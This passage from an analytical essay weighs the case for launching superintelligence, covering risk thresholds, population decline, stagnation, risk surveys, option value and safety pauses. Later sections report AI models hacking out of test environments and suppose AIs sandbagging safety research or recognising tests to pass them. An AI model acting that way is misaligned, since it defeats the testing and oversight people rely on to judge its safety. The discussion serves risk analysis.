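If K is 40, the now-or-never threshold falls only from 97% to 94%. If K is 1,400, it falls to 49%. With the same K and research that lowers the risk by 10% a year, the highest risk at which to launch immediately falls from 19% to about 10%. The now-or-never threshold reaches 1% only when K is nearly 135,000 years. Modest concern matters more if people also place little value on extra centuries. With a gamma of 0.9, caring about humanity's survival as much as one's own remaining 40 years lowers the threshold from 30% to 18%. So Häggström is right that Bostrom leaves out something important, but concern for humanity's survival overturns the result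 only if it is very strong or people want very long lives much less than Bostrom assumes.

Commenters disagreed about how strong the concern is. One argued that people's behaviour shows little of it, since birth rates are falling around the world and politics is mostly about the living. Bostrom made a similar point about governments, saying that they come closer to serving their existing citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally. They spend far more on services for people today than on preventing climate change, and often leave debts to later generations.

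The commenter Bostrom was answering replied that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether any exist. If everyone alive became infertile but went on to live a long and happy life, nobody alive would lose any years of life, so Bostrom's models would show no loss. Yet the commenter was confident that practically any elected politician would call it a catastrophe. Bostrom's evidence about budgets shows that governments do not treat future people as equals, but it gives no reason to think that governments, or the people they represent, are indifferent to the end of humanity.

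## Whether stagnation and superhuman AI are the only choices

Refusing the bet means giving up much less if progress can continue without superhuman AI. The fifth premise is that it can't, but this could be wrong in several ways. A shrinking population might keep innovating, growth might return after a pause, or AI that falls short of superintelligence might be enough to sustain progress.

### When population will peak

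Hanson wrote around 2023 that world population would peak in roughly thirty years. The United Nations (2024) projects a peak of about 10.3 billion people in the mid-2080s, followed by a fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. The US Census Bureau projects 10.9 billion people in 2100, according to *Human Extinction* (2025). The Global Burden of Disease study, cited in The Conversation's *Australians are having fewer babies*, forecasts a peak of 9.73 billion in 2064.

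The economists Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026), in *Terra Incognita*, are more pessimistic about births. They think world fertility has probably already fallen below the replacement rate, which has never happened before, even during wars or pandemics. According to Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, they expect world population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056, which is close to Hanson's date.

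The two sides largely agree about births today but disagree about what happens next. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick put the worldwide replacement rate at about 2.20 children per woman, higher than the usual 2.1 because more people die young in poor countries. *The Global Demographic Transition and Its Impact on Economic Power* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and Ye, 2026) cites the UN's estimate of actual fertility in 2024, which was 2.25, down from 4.98 in 1960. The American think tank AEI explains that the UN expects births to recover somewhat in countries whose populations have already peaked, and that a peak in world population around 2055 matches the UN's low-fertility scenario.

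Past recoveries in fertility have mostly been small or brief. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026) counts 55 countries and territories where fertility had dropped below 1.5 by 2006. It later rose by at least 0.2 in 40 of them, but 32 of those have since fallen back below 1.5. *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* (Geruso and Spears, 2026) looks instead at how many children women have over their lifetimes, and finds no rebound where that number has fallen low.

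Forecasters have also tended to expect fertility recoveries that never came. The economist David Weil (2024) notes in *Replacement Fertility is Neither Natural nor Optimal nor Likely* that in 1992 the UN expected Japanese fertility to reach 1.7 by 2020, but it was 1.36 in 2019. Births in 37 countries recently fell 9.3% short of the UN's projections, according to Aris. The earlier peak therefore looks more likely, though Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick themselves say they do not know whether fertility will recover.

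The date of the peak affects Hanson's deadline because each extra year of growth before it counts as a full year of progress. If the UN is right, his middle estimate of remaining innovation rises from 73 years' worth to a little over 100.

### What a smaller population would cost

Low fertility leaves fewer workers to support each retired person. To measure the effect, Weil divides the number of working-age people by the needs of the whole population. In one version, a person over 65 needs 1.27 times as much as a working-age adult, and someone under 20 needs 0.72 times as much.

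He then compares populations with stable age structures. If a population shrinks by 2% a year, roughly the rate when women have one child each at an average age of 35, consumption per person is 14.5% lower than in a population of constant size. The gap is 7.5% if people of all ages have the same needs. The larger loss equals about eight years of growth at 2% a year. It matters, but it happens only once and is much smaller than the alarm about falling births would suggest.

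The transition can be more painful. Weil calculates that in South Korea the number of workers relative to needs will fall by 32.5% between 2020 and 2050. But part of that fall is the end of a temporary advantage. When births first decline, a country has few children to support and not yet many old people, so 2020 was an unusually good year to start from.

These calculations leave out the loss of new ideas, which the stagnation argument depends on. Weil (2026) includes it, along with debt, capital and natural resources, in *How Much Would Continued Low Fertility Affect the US Standard of Living?* He still finds that the effect of low fertility on American living standards is "negative but small" and arrives only after a long adjustment. Returning to replacement fertility would lower living standards for several decades, because the extra children would need support before they could work.

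Weil is optimistic about ideas partly because a smaller world population could still include more researchers. In a projection he cites, world population starts to fall in 2075, but the number of people with secondary education is still rising in 2100. Countries such as China and India are educating more of their people, and education policy can produce scientists more directly than a higher birth rate can. Brink Lindsey of the Niskanen Center, a think tank, adds another measure, the search for "missing Einsteins", people with great talent who never get the chance to use it. In *Technological progress vs. diminishing returns* (2023), he calls such measures stopgaps because the share of people who do research cannot rise forever.

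If the world could increase the share of people who do research tenfold, it could keep the number of researchers constant for about 230 years while its population fell by 1% a year. But a constant number of researchers may not sustain growth. Lindsey reports an estimate that American research effort grew by about 4% a year from the 1930s to the 2000s, while the productivity of that effort fell by more than 5% a year. If the number of researchers had to keep growing by 4% a year despite the same population decline, the tenfold increase would be enough for only 46 years. Recruiting more researchers could therefore keep innovation going for centuries, but probably not at today's pace.

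Losing researchers may also slow discovery less than proportionally, because different people often make the same discovery independently. Suppose there is an 86% chance that somebody finds a particular idea within ten years. If half the researchers left and the rest searched just as hard, the chance would fall to 63% rather than halving to 43%, because some of those who left would only have found what others found anyway.

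Comparisons between countries also cast doubt on the demographic premise. NBER's *How Do Falling Birth Rates Affect Economic Growth?* describes research in which countries with lower birth rates had higher income per worker and no lower total output. A birth rate one percentage point lower was associated with productivity growth about half a percentage point a year faster over thirty years. Countries with lower birth rates also patented more labour-saving technology. A summary from MIT suggests this is because companies have more reason to automate when young workers are scarce. As evidence, it reports that countries that lost more soldiers in wars later had higher income per person, while civilian deaths were associated with lower income.

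This is good evidence that a country can grow richer as its workforce shrinks. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if every country's workforce shrank together, because a single shrinking country can still use ideas from the rest of the world. MIT also warns that the coming changes are larger and faster than past ones, with China's working-age population expected to fall from 1 billion to about 300 million by 2100.

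Governments could instead try to raise the birth rate. Weil calculates, from the middle of a range of published estimates, that raising American fertility from 1.71 to replacement would cost about $387 billion a year, or roughly half the 2020 defence budget. That is affordable for a country that believes the alternative is permanent stagnation. But it may not work, because Geruso and Spears warn that such policies can raise births in a given year without much changing how many children women have in total. In Singapore, fertility fell to a record low of 0.87 in 2025 after years of similar efforts, and the government has set aside nearly S$7 billion for marriage and parenthood incentives in 2026.

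### Whether stagnation would last

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill gave a 35% probability to stagnation this century, meaning a slowdown in economic growth without a global catastrophe. He thought it the most likely of four broad possibilities. The forecaster Eli Lifland replied that 35% was far too high and put the probability at 5%. Estimates from Lifland and four other forecasters also averaged 5%, ranging from 1% to 10%.

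Much of the gap comes from their different expectations about AI. Lifland thought there was an 80% chance of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy as much as the industrial revolution did, by 2100, and he read MacAskill as giving it only about 33%. If we exclude the cases with such AI, MacAskill's 35% chance of stagnation becomes 35 out of 67, or 52%, and Lifland's 5% becomes 5 out of 20, or 25%. So MacAskill, who took stagnation more seriously than most, thought it about as likely as not without transformative AI, whereas the argument's first premise treats it as certain.

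Lifland had two main reasons for a lower figure even without AI. He expected that if stagnation threatened, at least some countries would try human cloning or genetic enhancement to produce more gifted researchers, despite the taboos, because success could make them world powers. He also thought that economic statistics miss much of the value of software and the internet, so research productivity may have fallen less than it seems. Neither reason is conclusive, because few people would welcome cloning or genetic enhancement, and the second reason would need to hold for decades.

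MacAskill and Lifland also disagreed about how long stagnation would last. MacAskill pointed out that even a 90% chance of a couple of centuries and a 10% chance of 10,000 years gives an average of more than 1,000 years. A single country could restart progress, but he feared that a global culture hostile to science might stop any country from trying, and that a smaller population would make an exception less likely. Lifland expected it to last about 600 years on average. He thought the world would stay diverse enough for a few cultures with high fertility to outgrow the rest.

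Hanson expects growth to resume for the same reason, after some centuries. A group of one million people that doubled every 25 years would reach eight billion in about 325 years, which fits his estimate, but it would have to keep its high birth rate all that time. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect even very religious societies to hold fertility at only about 1.8 children per woman, so a recovery would probably have to start with small groups that resist the culture around them.

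A pause can still be dangerous even if it ends. MacAskill's greatest worry about stagnation is that the world could get stuck at a level of technology where people know how to make devastating weapons but not how to defend against them. If such a world faced a 0.1% risk of extinction each year, the risk would reach 18% over two centuries, and extinction would be almost certain over 10,000 years. In MacAskill's example, with a 90% chance of the shorter pause and a 10% chance of the longer one, the total risk would be about 26%.

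This gives people who give future generations full weight a much better reason to take the bet than the delay alone, which would justify a risk of only about one in a million. If stagnation has a 52% chance of happening without AI, and a 26% chance of then ending in extinction, avoiding it would justify a risk of up to 14%. With Lifland's 25% chance of stagnation, the figure is about 7%. Both figures assume that continued growth would soon bring effective defences. That is the optimistic part of MacAskill's argument, since growth can also bring new weapons.

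The danger also depends on how a stagnant world responds to it. People who had stopped inventing could still build refuges, stockpile vaccines and control dangerous materials. If they cut the yearly risk to 0.01%, the 14% would fall to about 4%. Similarly, in a world held back by repeated disasters, Lifland would rather prevent the disasters and prepare for recovery than speed up technology in general.

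### What today's AI adds to research

The argument assumes that only AGI can replace the missing researchers. Events in 2026 make this harder to believe, at least in mathematics. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Scott Aaronson describes a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central claim about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. OpenAI's AI found the proof, and the company released it in October. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contained a completely new construction. In November, AI also helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

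AI can therefore find important new ideas before it can do nearly all intellectual work. But mathematics suits it unusually well, because a computer can check a proof without waiting for an experiment. A new drug still has to go through trials in people, and a new material has to survive years of use.

Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 American and British scientists, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while 25% said it had shrunk. The researchers concluded that the bottleneck moves to later stages such as testing and checking. If a scientist with a 40-hour week spent all seven saved hours on equally useful research, they would get about 21% more done. That would offset about 19 years of population decline at 1% a year. The growing backlogs suggest that the true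 gain is smaller, because untested hypotheses are of little use.

Software shows a similar pattern, even though programmers can test their work quickly. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had told them to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the company did not have to undo a larger share of them. But according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang estimated that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% and software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

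The next table shows a new calculation of how gains of this size would affect long-run growth if AI never got any better. It uses Jones's assumption that ideas get harder to find. Growth starts at 2% a year. The number of researchers stays constant until 2056 and then falls by 1% a year, while AI gives each researcher a single, permanent increase in output.

| Lasting gain from AI | Growth in 2056 | Growth in 2100 | Income in 2100 compared with today |
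|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7% | 0.26% | 1.7 times |
| 30% more output | 0.8% | 0.27% | 1.8 times |
| Twice the output | 0.9% | 0.29% | 2.1 times |
| Ten times the output | 1.1% | 0.32% | 3.4 times |

A single improvement in AI makes people richer but hardly changes the growth rate by the end of the century. Better tools help researchers find the easier ideas sooner, but the number of researchers is still shrinking when they reach the harder ones. Adding researchers would not change this much either. Even if their number grew by 2% a year until 2056 and AI brought a 30% gain, growth in 2100 would be only about 0.3%.

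The calculation may be too pessimistic because computers can run more copies of the same AI every year, so AI could do more and more research even if its abilities stopped improving. This helps only if people don't hold up the rest of the work. Lindsey describes a model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones in which the tasks that remain hard to automate limit growth, however fast the others become. If AI did nine-tenths of all research instantly and people still had to do the last tenth at their old speed, output could rise tenfold at most (the bottom row of the table). For a larger gain, AI would also have to take over the experiments and the checking, perhaps with robots.

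### Proposals to stop short of superintelligence

An AI that could do every step of research as well as people, at a reasonable cost, would be close to AGI. Stopping there would be a third option. Several writers have proposed ways to get many of the benefits of advanced AI while limiting what it can do.

An early alternative is "tool" AI, which Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012). He compared it to Google Maps, which finds the best route and shows it to the driver but does nothing to make the driver take it. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler suggested a large collection of specialised services, each with a limited task, instead of a single system that pursues its own goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed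 a "Scientist AI" that would develop theories about the world and answer questions, with honest estimates of its uncertainty, but would not act.

These proposals mostly limit what AI does on its own, not how capable it is. A system that only answers questions could still be far better than people in practically every field, which would make it a superintelligence. It might be safer because it would have no plans of its own, though someone could still use its answers to build a weapon. Drexler and Bengio therefore offer a way to make the bet less risky as much as a way to avoid it.

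The physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes a firmer limit in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He would allow AI to be highly autonomous, highly general or highly intelligent, but not all three at once. To enforce this, he would legally cap the computation that anyone may use to train or run a system. A company could then build an outstanding AI for designing drugs, but not one that could also run the company. The cap would need regular revision, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same amount of computation.

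The usual reply is that competition would not let development stop there. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that systems that act for themselves will outperform those that only advise, because they can choose what to learn from and don't have to wait for a person to read and approve each step. A company or country that kept to tools would therefore fall behind. Branwen was right that development would not stop at tools, since developers already sell AI agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision.

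But the reply doesn't rescue the argument for the bet. If competition makes superintelligence unavoidable, stagnation isn't a real possibility, and fear of it is no reason to hurry. The useful questions would be how to make the launch safer and who should control it. If governments can hold competitors back, they can choose whether to launch, and they could use the same power to permit only limited AI. A defender of the bet has to explain why the world could give up AGI entirely, and so stagnate, but couldn't stop somewhere in between.

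A complete ban may be easier to police than a partial one, because inspectors can look for large computing centres more easily than they can judge how general or autonomous a system is. Limited AI also makes the forbidden kind easier to build, since a tool that writes excellent code can help design its successor. A partial ban might therefore fail where a complete one would hold, which is a fairly good reason to doubt that a middle course would last for centuries. But it could still last several decades, which is long enough for safety research to make a difference.

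### How likely stagnation is with today's AI

If AI stayed at its present level, growth would probably slow a great deal this century. The table suggests growth of about 0.3% a year by 2100, at which incomes would take more than two centuries to double. Some people would already call that stagnation. But the table rests on one estimate of how quickly ideas get harder to find. In the older growth models, which assume ideas don't get harder to find, growth would still be about 1.3% in 2100 even with no help from AI. The table also leaves out the effects of more copies of AI and a larger share of people in research.

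MacAskill's 52% and Lifland's 25% are reasonable starting points for the chance of stagnation without transformative AI. Birth forecasts have since fallen, which makes stagnation more likely, but AI has become far more useful to researchers, which makes it less likely. Allowing for both, if AI stayed at today's level, the chance that innovation would nearly stop by 2100 is perhaps one in three. Over two or three centuries of falling population, it would be well above one half, though it is hard to imagine AI not improving for that long.

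A one-in-three chance of stagnation does not raise the acceptable risk much. In the first worked example, the threshold was 33% with healthy progress and 47% with certain stagnation. With a one-in-three chance of stagnation, it is 38%. If limited AI also made the healthy future somewhat better, worth 110 instead of 100, the threshold would fall back to 33%.

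## How large the risk is and whether waiting lowers it

To use any of these thresholds, people need an estimate of the risk. Published estimates run from almost zero to near certainty and often measure different things.

### What the estimates measure

In 2023 Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, and 1,321 of them estimated the probability that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, which was higher because a minority gave very high figures. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey, three of the four versions of the question had a median of 5%, and the fourth had a median of 10%.

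The estimates depend much more on who answers. When the audience of a public event at Harvard answered nearly the same question beforehand, the median was between 40% and 60%. The audience had chosen to attend, so they were probably more worried than most people. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), the AI experts who knew least about safety research were also the least concerned. This doesn't show whose estimates are better, because learning about the dangers may make people worry, but worried people may also be more likely to study them.

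*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the 2023 question. These models learn from human writing, so their answers are closer to a summary of published opinion than to independent evidence.

Some people who build AI give higher figures than the typical researcher. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic. In September 2026, Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He considers current models low-risk, but wrote that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and is "not clearly on track" to find one. His estimate is at least twice the researchers' median, even though their question had no deadline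 and also counted a permanent loss of control that people survive.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists well-known people's estimates of the risk from AI, from less than 0.01% for Yann LeCun to 99.9% for Roman Yampolskiy. Geoffrey Hinton's estimate is 10 to 20% and Yoshua Bengio's is 20%. The list comes from secondary sources, and some of these people mean extinction while others include any permanent loss of control. Other forecasts are about smaller disasters. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* includes forecasts of AI directly killing more than 10% of the world's population, which could leave over seven billion survivors.

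The threshold formula uses the probability of catastrophe if someone launches superintelligence, whereas most published estimates also allow for the chance that nobody does. If Hubinger's figure were exactly 10%, and he thought a launch within the decade was 50% likely, his estimate of the risk given a launch would be 20%.

Nobody can check these numbers against past frequencies, because no superintelligence has ever been launched, and a failed launch might leave nobody to record it. Survival is also only weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose someone thinks the risk over the next ten years is equally likely to be 1% or 20%. If humanity survives those years, the probability that the higher figure was right falls only from 50% to 45%.

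Forecasts of what AI will be able to do are easier to check. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven famous mathematics problems, so a success would be easy to recognise. The great majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of company leaders' warnings that superintelligence is imminent. If the leaders are right, safety researchers have less time before a launch than these experts think. But someone with a good record of predicting what AI can do may still be unable to predict whether it will kill everyone.

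Most of the estimates between the extremes are roughly 5 to 20%, a range in which the models give different answers. If research lowers the risk by 10% a year, launching at once or within months is best anywhere in that range under Bostrom's basic model. Under Jones's model, someone with a gamma of 2 who expects only faster growth from AI should refuse, because the highest risk worth accepting is 4.9%. A more precise estimate would not resolve this difference, and it matters more whether waiting would lower the risk.

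### The value of waiting before an irreversible step

People can postpone launching superintelligence and still launch it later, but they may not be able to undo a launch. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed this kind of choice in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), using the example of whether to develop a natural area. The owners can build later if they wait, but they cannot get the wilderness back after building. When they expect to learn more about what the area is worth, building now has a further disadvantage, because it gives up the chance to act on what they learn. This holds even for someone indifferent to risk. The benefit of keeping the choice open is called *option value*.

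The first worked example valued catastrophe at 0, the status quo at 100 and success at 150. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is equally likely to be 5% or 55%. The average risk is 30%, so launching now is worth 105, which is better than never launching. But suppose a few years of study would reveal which figure is right, while the delay would lower the value of success to 145. People would then launch if the risk was 5%, which is worth about 138, and decline if it was 55%, which leaves them with 100. Waiting is therefore worth about 119 on average, even though the study does not make the AI safer.

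The stagnation argument implies that waiting is also irreversible, because the opportunity to build the AI may disappear. With the status quo valued at 100, waiting is better in this example unless the chance of losing the opportunity is above about 74%. If stagnation lowers the status quo to 80, the threshold drops to 13%. The decline Hanson describes takes decades, so a few years of study would probably keep the chance below even 13%, but a delay of two generations might not.

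Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), apply similar reasoning to a technology that speeds up growth but may prove harmful. In their model, people learn about the danger over time, and industries that have adopted the technology may be unable to abandon it if it proves harmful. The best policy is then to adopt it gradually and speed up as confidence grows. If the possible damage is large and rises with the technology's productivity, faster growth is a reason to adopt it more slowly, because there is more to lose. This is a good answer to the idea that larger benefits always justify faster adoption. But gradual adoption limits the damage only if a small deployment can do only limited harm, which may not be true of superintelligence.

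Governments are not doing what this theory recommends. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan points out that the United States and China are speeding up investment in AGI while acknowledging that it could cause a global catastrophe. Tan models this as a race. A country that expects its rival to launch gains little from keeping its own options open, even if everyone would be better off if both waited.

### When to stop waiting

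Waiting also exposes humanity to other dangers. Binder's rule, which Bostrom cites, balances these against the benefit of another year of safety research.

Let h be the yearly risk from other threats and r the rate at which research lowers the risk p of a launch. A year's research adds about rp to the chance of success, while the other threats remove h(1 − p). These are equal when

**p = h / (h + r)**

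If other threats carry a risk of 0.1% a year and research lowers the launch risk by 10% a year, this gives the launch risk of about 1% mentioned earlier. If h is zero, there is no reason to launch before it is perfectly safe. If h stays above zero forever, humanity will eventually die out without superintelligence, so launching is always right eventually, however dangerous it is today.

The formula closely resembles Bostrom's for people now alive. If h is 2.5%, the share of people who die each year in his model, and research lowers the risk by 10% a year, the result is again about 19%. The main difference is that in Bostrom's formula individuals die during the wait, while in this one the species may go extinct.

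This difference can reverse the effect of bad news about safety research. Suppose the risk starts at 50%, and research lowers it by 1% a year instead of 10%. For people now alive, the best wait falls from 9.4 years to none, because so little research gets done before they die. Under Binder's rule, with other threats at 0.1% a year, the best wait rises from 38 years to about 170.

Binder's rule also implies that frightened governments will accept more risk than is good for humanity. A government that sees a 1% yearly chance of being destroyed in a war would launch the AI when the AI's risk was still almost 9%, although everyone else should wait until that risk falls to 1%. Publishing a new safety technique could then do harm if it lowers the risk enough for that government to launch, but not enough for the rest of the world.

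The risk from other threats may depend on how fast the economy grows. In a 2020 paper cited by Bostrom, Leopold Aschenbrenner suggests that people can now build weapons capable of ending civilisation but are not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Faster growth could shorten this period and improve the odds of long-run survival, even if it raises the danger for a while. That is a reason to value growth, but it favours an early launch only if the launch adds less risk than the growth removes.

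### Pausing once the system exists

The delay formulas assume that safety research proceeds at a steady rate. Bostrom thinks it will speed up once developers have built AGI but not yet launched it. Until AGI exists, researchers have to work with weaker systems and hope that their methods carry over. Once it exists, they can examine the real system, run it under tight restrictions and use it to help with the research. He expects a burst of progress that slows as they use up the easiest ideas.

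In one version of Bostrom's model, research lowers the risk at a rate of 70% a year for 3.6 months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five more years and 2% a year after that. He also assumes a 3% discount rate, a doubled quality of life after success and a gamma of 0.26. The table shows the best pause if AGI were ready today. The last column is calculated from his rates.

| Risk when AGI is ready | Best pause | Risk at launch |
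|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 1% |
| 5% | 3.6 months | 3.5% |
| 20% | 1.3 years | 10% |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 26% |
| 80% | 6.3 years | 32% |
| 99% | 6.3 years | 40% |

The pauses end when research slows down, because further delay would then do more harm than good. They are short only because of the burst of fast research before that. If research lowered the risk by a steady 5% a year and everything else stayed the same, the best pause starting from a 50% risk would last about nine years, and the risk at launch would be 31%. Bostrom gives plausible reasons to expect a burst, but no measurements of its size.

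The best length for a pause also depends on the death rate during it. AI just short of AGI might raise that rate by helping people make biological weapons or by pushing countries towards war. According to Bostrom, if the risk from AGI starts at 80%, a doubled death rate would shorten the best pause from 6.3 to 2.6 years. If medicine had instead already cut the death rate to the level he expects after a successful launch, the best pause would be 18 years.

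The prospect of a burst can also be a reason to reach AGI sooner. Suppose AGI is five years away, the risk starts at 50% and research lowers it by 5% a year until then. Bostrom finds that people should skip those five years if they could, then pause for 1.3 years as before. They would launch at a risk of 26% instead of 20%, but would avoid five years in which about 12% of them would die. He calls this strategy "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

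This advice has limits even in his own model. With AGI five years away and a starting risk of 80%, he finds no benefit in hurrying. Someone who counts future generations would also want the five years of research, because they lower the risk at launch by six percentage points and, at 0.1% a year, add only about half a point of risk from other threats. The corrected version of Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma*, which uses Jones's growth model, also finds that some pause is best in certain cases.

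### Testing and the lack of a second try

A pause can also reveal how dangerous a system is. In Bostrom's testing model, the risk when AGI becomes available is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%. Each time research has lowered the risk by another fifth, people run a test, and the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. With the rates above, the first test comes after about ten weeks, when the average risk is 40%. Bostrom's assumptions imply that a pass lowers this estimate to 24% and a failure raises it to 64%.

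The best plan is then to launch when the test results are good enough, and otherwise keep working, instead of setting a date in advance. The average wait is 1.4 years for a system whose risk began at 1% and 8.9 years for one whose risk began at 99%. Compared with the best fixed pause, testing moves the average launch from 3.9 to about 5 years after AGI and lowers the average risk from 22.9% to 20.6%. But if research in the five-year stage lowers the risk by 10% a year instead of 5%, testing makes the average launch two years earlier, at a slightly higher risk.

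Bostrom acknowledges that such tests are better at exposing terrible systems than at distinguishing a 10% risk from a 20% one. Many published estimates fall in that range. He adds that testing helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

Eliezer Yudkowsky raises a more basic objection in *AGI Ruin* (2022), that alignment has to work on the "first critical try" because nobody would survive a failure to learn from it. Experience with weaker systems may not make up for this, because an AI that can't yet overpower people may behave well for reasons that no longer apply once it can.

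The objection makes evidence from before the launch more valuable, since it may be impossible to gather any afterwards, but it also gives reason to doubt that evidence. If an AI's good behaviour under restrictions doesn't continue once they are lifted, passing a test means little and much of Bostrom's burst of progress may be an illusion.

An incident in 2026 supports both sides. Maxwell reports that while OpenAI was testing a model in an isolated environment, the model hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. People survived this failure and can learn from it, so some warnings do come before a fatal mistake. But the model reached the outside world during a test, and a superintelligence that did the same would be out before anyone had decided to release it.

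### Evidence on safety progress

Bostrom tries rates of safety progress from zero to 99% a year but does not estimate which is right. Hubinger doubts that Anthropic is on track to align superintelligence, which suggests the rate is low.

Researchers may also have less time than they hoped. In its August 2026 safety report, which Maxwell summarises, Anthropic still rated the risk of catastrophic harm from highly capable AI doing research on its own as low. But it was less confident of this than before and saw "early signs of potential acceleration". If AGI arrives sooner, people have to do more of the safety research after it exists. In Bostrom's model, with a risk of 80% today, the best pause is 2.2 years if AGI is five years away and 6.3 years if it is ready now.

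If safety research partly succeeded, how long people would want to wait would depend on how much risk they accept. Suppose researchers built monitors that caught most but not all dangerous behaviour. People who would launch at a 20% risk would have reason to pause briefly to apply them. Those who want the risk below 1% would need far stronger assurance that a system is safe, and so a much longer wait.

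Bostrom's burst of progress requires researchers to study a finished system safely. The Hugging Face attack casts doubt on whether they can, and Maxwell says that Anthropic and Meta later acknowledged hacks by their own AI systems. If a finished system could escape during the pause, pausing to study it would carry some of the risk of launching it. That would be a reason to do more of the research before AGI exists, contrary to Bostrom's advice to hurry.

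The burst also depends partly on AI help with the research, and an AI might do worse work than it is capable of without anyone noticing. If this slowed the burst by three-eighths, 1.3 years of research would lower a 50% risk to 33% instead of 26%. With Bostrom's other assumptions unchanged, the best pause would lengthen from 1.3 to nearly four years.

Bostrom assumes that a system fails his tests with a probability equal to its real risk. But an AI that recognised a test might behave better than usual during it, and passing would then be weaker evidence that the AI is safe.

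If half of all failures in the testing model became passes because the AI recognised the test, the first pass would lower the estimated risk from 40% to 34% instead of 24%. A failure would still raise it to 64%. Decision-makers should therefore require more passes and launch later. But if the AI recognised every test and always passed, testing would provide no information, and only research that made the system safer could justify a delay.

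### How a pause could backfire

Bostrom lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. A pause that comes too early may seem pointless and leave people unwilling to pause again when it would help more. If only some countries take part, AI development may move to less careful ones. An exemption for national security could move it into the armed forces, with less public oversight. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so AI could advance abruptly when it ends, without giving people a chance to adapt to intermediate systems. Enforcement might require powers that push governments towards totalitarianism. Even an unsuccessful campaign could discredit later warnings if no catastrophe follows, though it might also attract money for safety research.

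He doesn't estimate how likely any of this is, but a simple calculation shows how much the timing matters. Suppose the risk is 50%, and a pause that backfires lets a careless developer launch the technology at a risk of 80%. A pause of 1.3 years during the burst lowers the risk to 26% if it works, so it reduces the risk on average if the chance of backfiring is below 44%. The same pause before AGI exists, when research lowers the risk by 5% a year, lowers it only to 47% if it works, so the chance of backfiring must be below about 10%.

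The danger also depends on who imposes the pause. Bostrom sees the fewest problems when the leading developer uses its lead over competitors to take extra precautions. Such a pause requires no new authority and ends by itself when a rival catches up. A government moratorium could last longer, but it carries a greater risk of bureaucracy and military control. A strictly enforced worldwide ban, like the one Yudkowsky and Soares propose, is the hardest to evade and the most likely to become permanent.

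Bostrom puts the current lead at a few months. In his model, a lead of 3.6 months would be enough for the fastest stage of research, which lowers a risk of 50% to 35%. Lowering it to 26% would take another year, and competitors would have to stop too. If the United States and China are in a close race, he suggests that both suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors to check that their biggest AI centres are idle.

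## Whether expected value is the right guide to a bet made once

All the acceptable-risk thresholds so far come from averages. In the first worked example, a launch at a risk of 33% is worth 100 on average, the same as the status quo, but the actual outcome would be worth either 150 or nothing. A casino can rely on averages because it takes millions of bets. Humanity would launch superintelligence only once, so it is not obvious why an average should decide whether to do it.

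### A defence that does not need repetition

The simplest defence of expected value depends on repetition. By the law of large numbers, someone who takes the same independent bet many times will very probably average close to its expected value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility* objects that people make many important decisions only once or a few times, such as whom to marry. The objection is even stronger for launching superhuman AI, because a failure would prevent any further bets.

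The standard theory has a different foundation. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a result about preferences among gambles that meet four conditions, which a companion article, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), sets out:

- *Completeness:* the person can rank any two gambles, or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity:* someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
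- *Continuity:* if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- *Independence:* a preference between two gambles stays the same if each is mixed, in the same proportion, with the same third gamble.

Anyone who meets these conditions chooses as if maximising the average of some set of numbers, which economists call utilities. None of the conditions depends on the choice being repeated, so the result applies to a choice made once.

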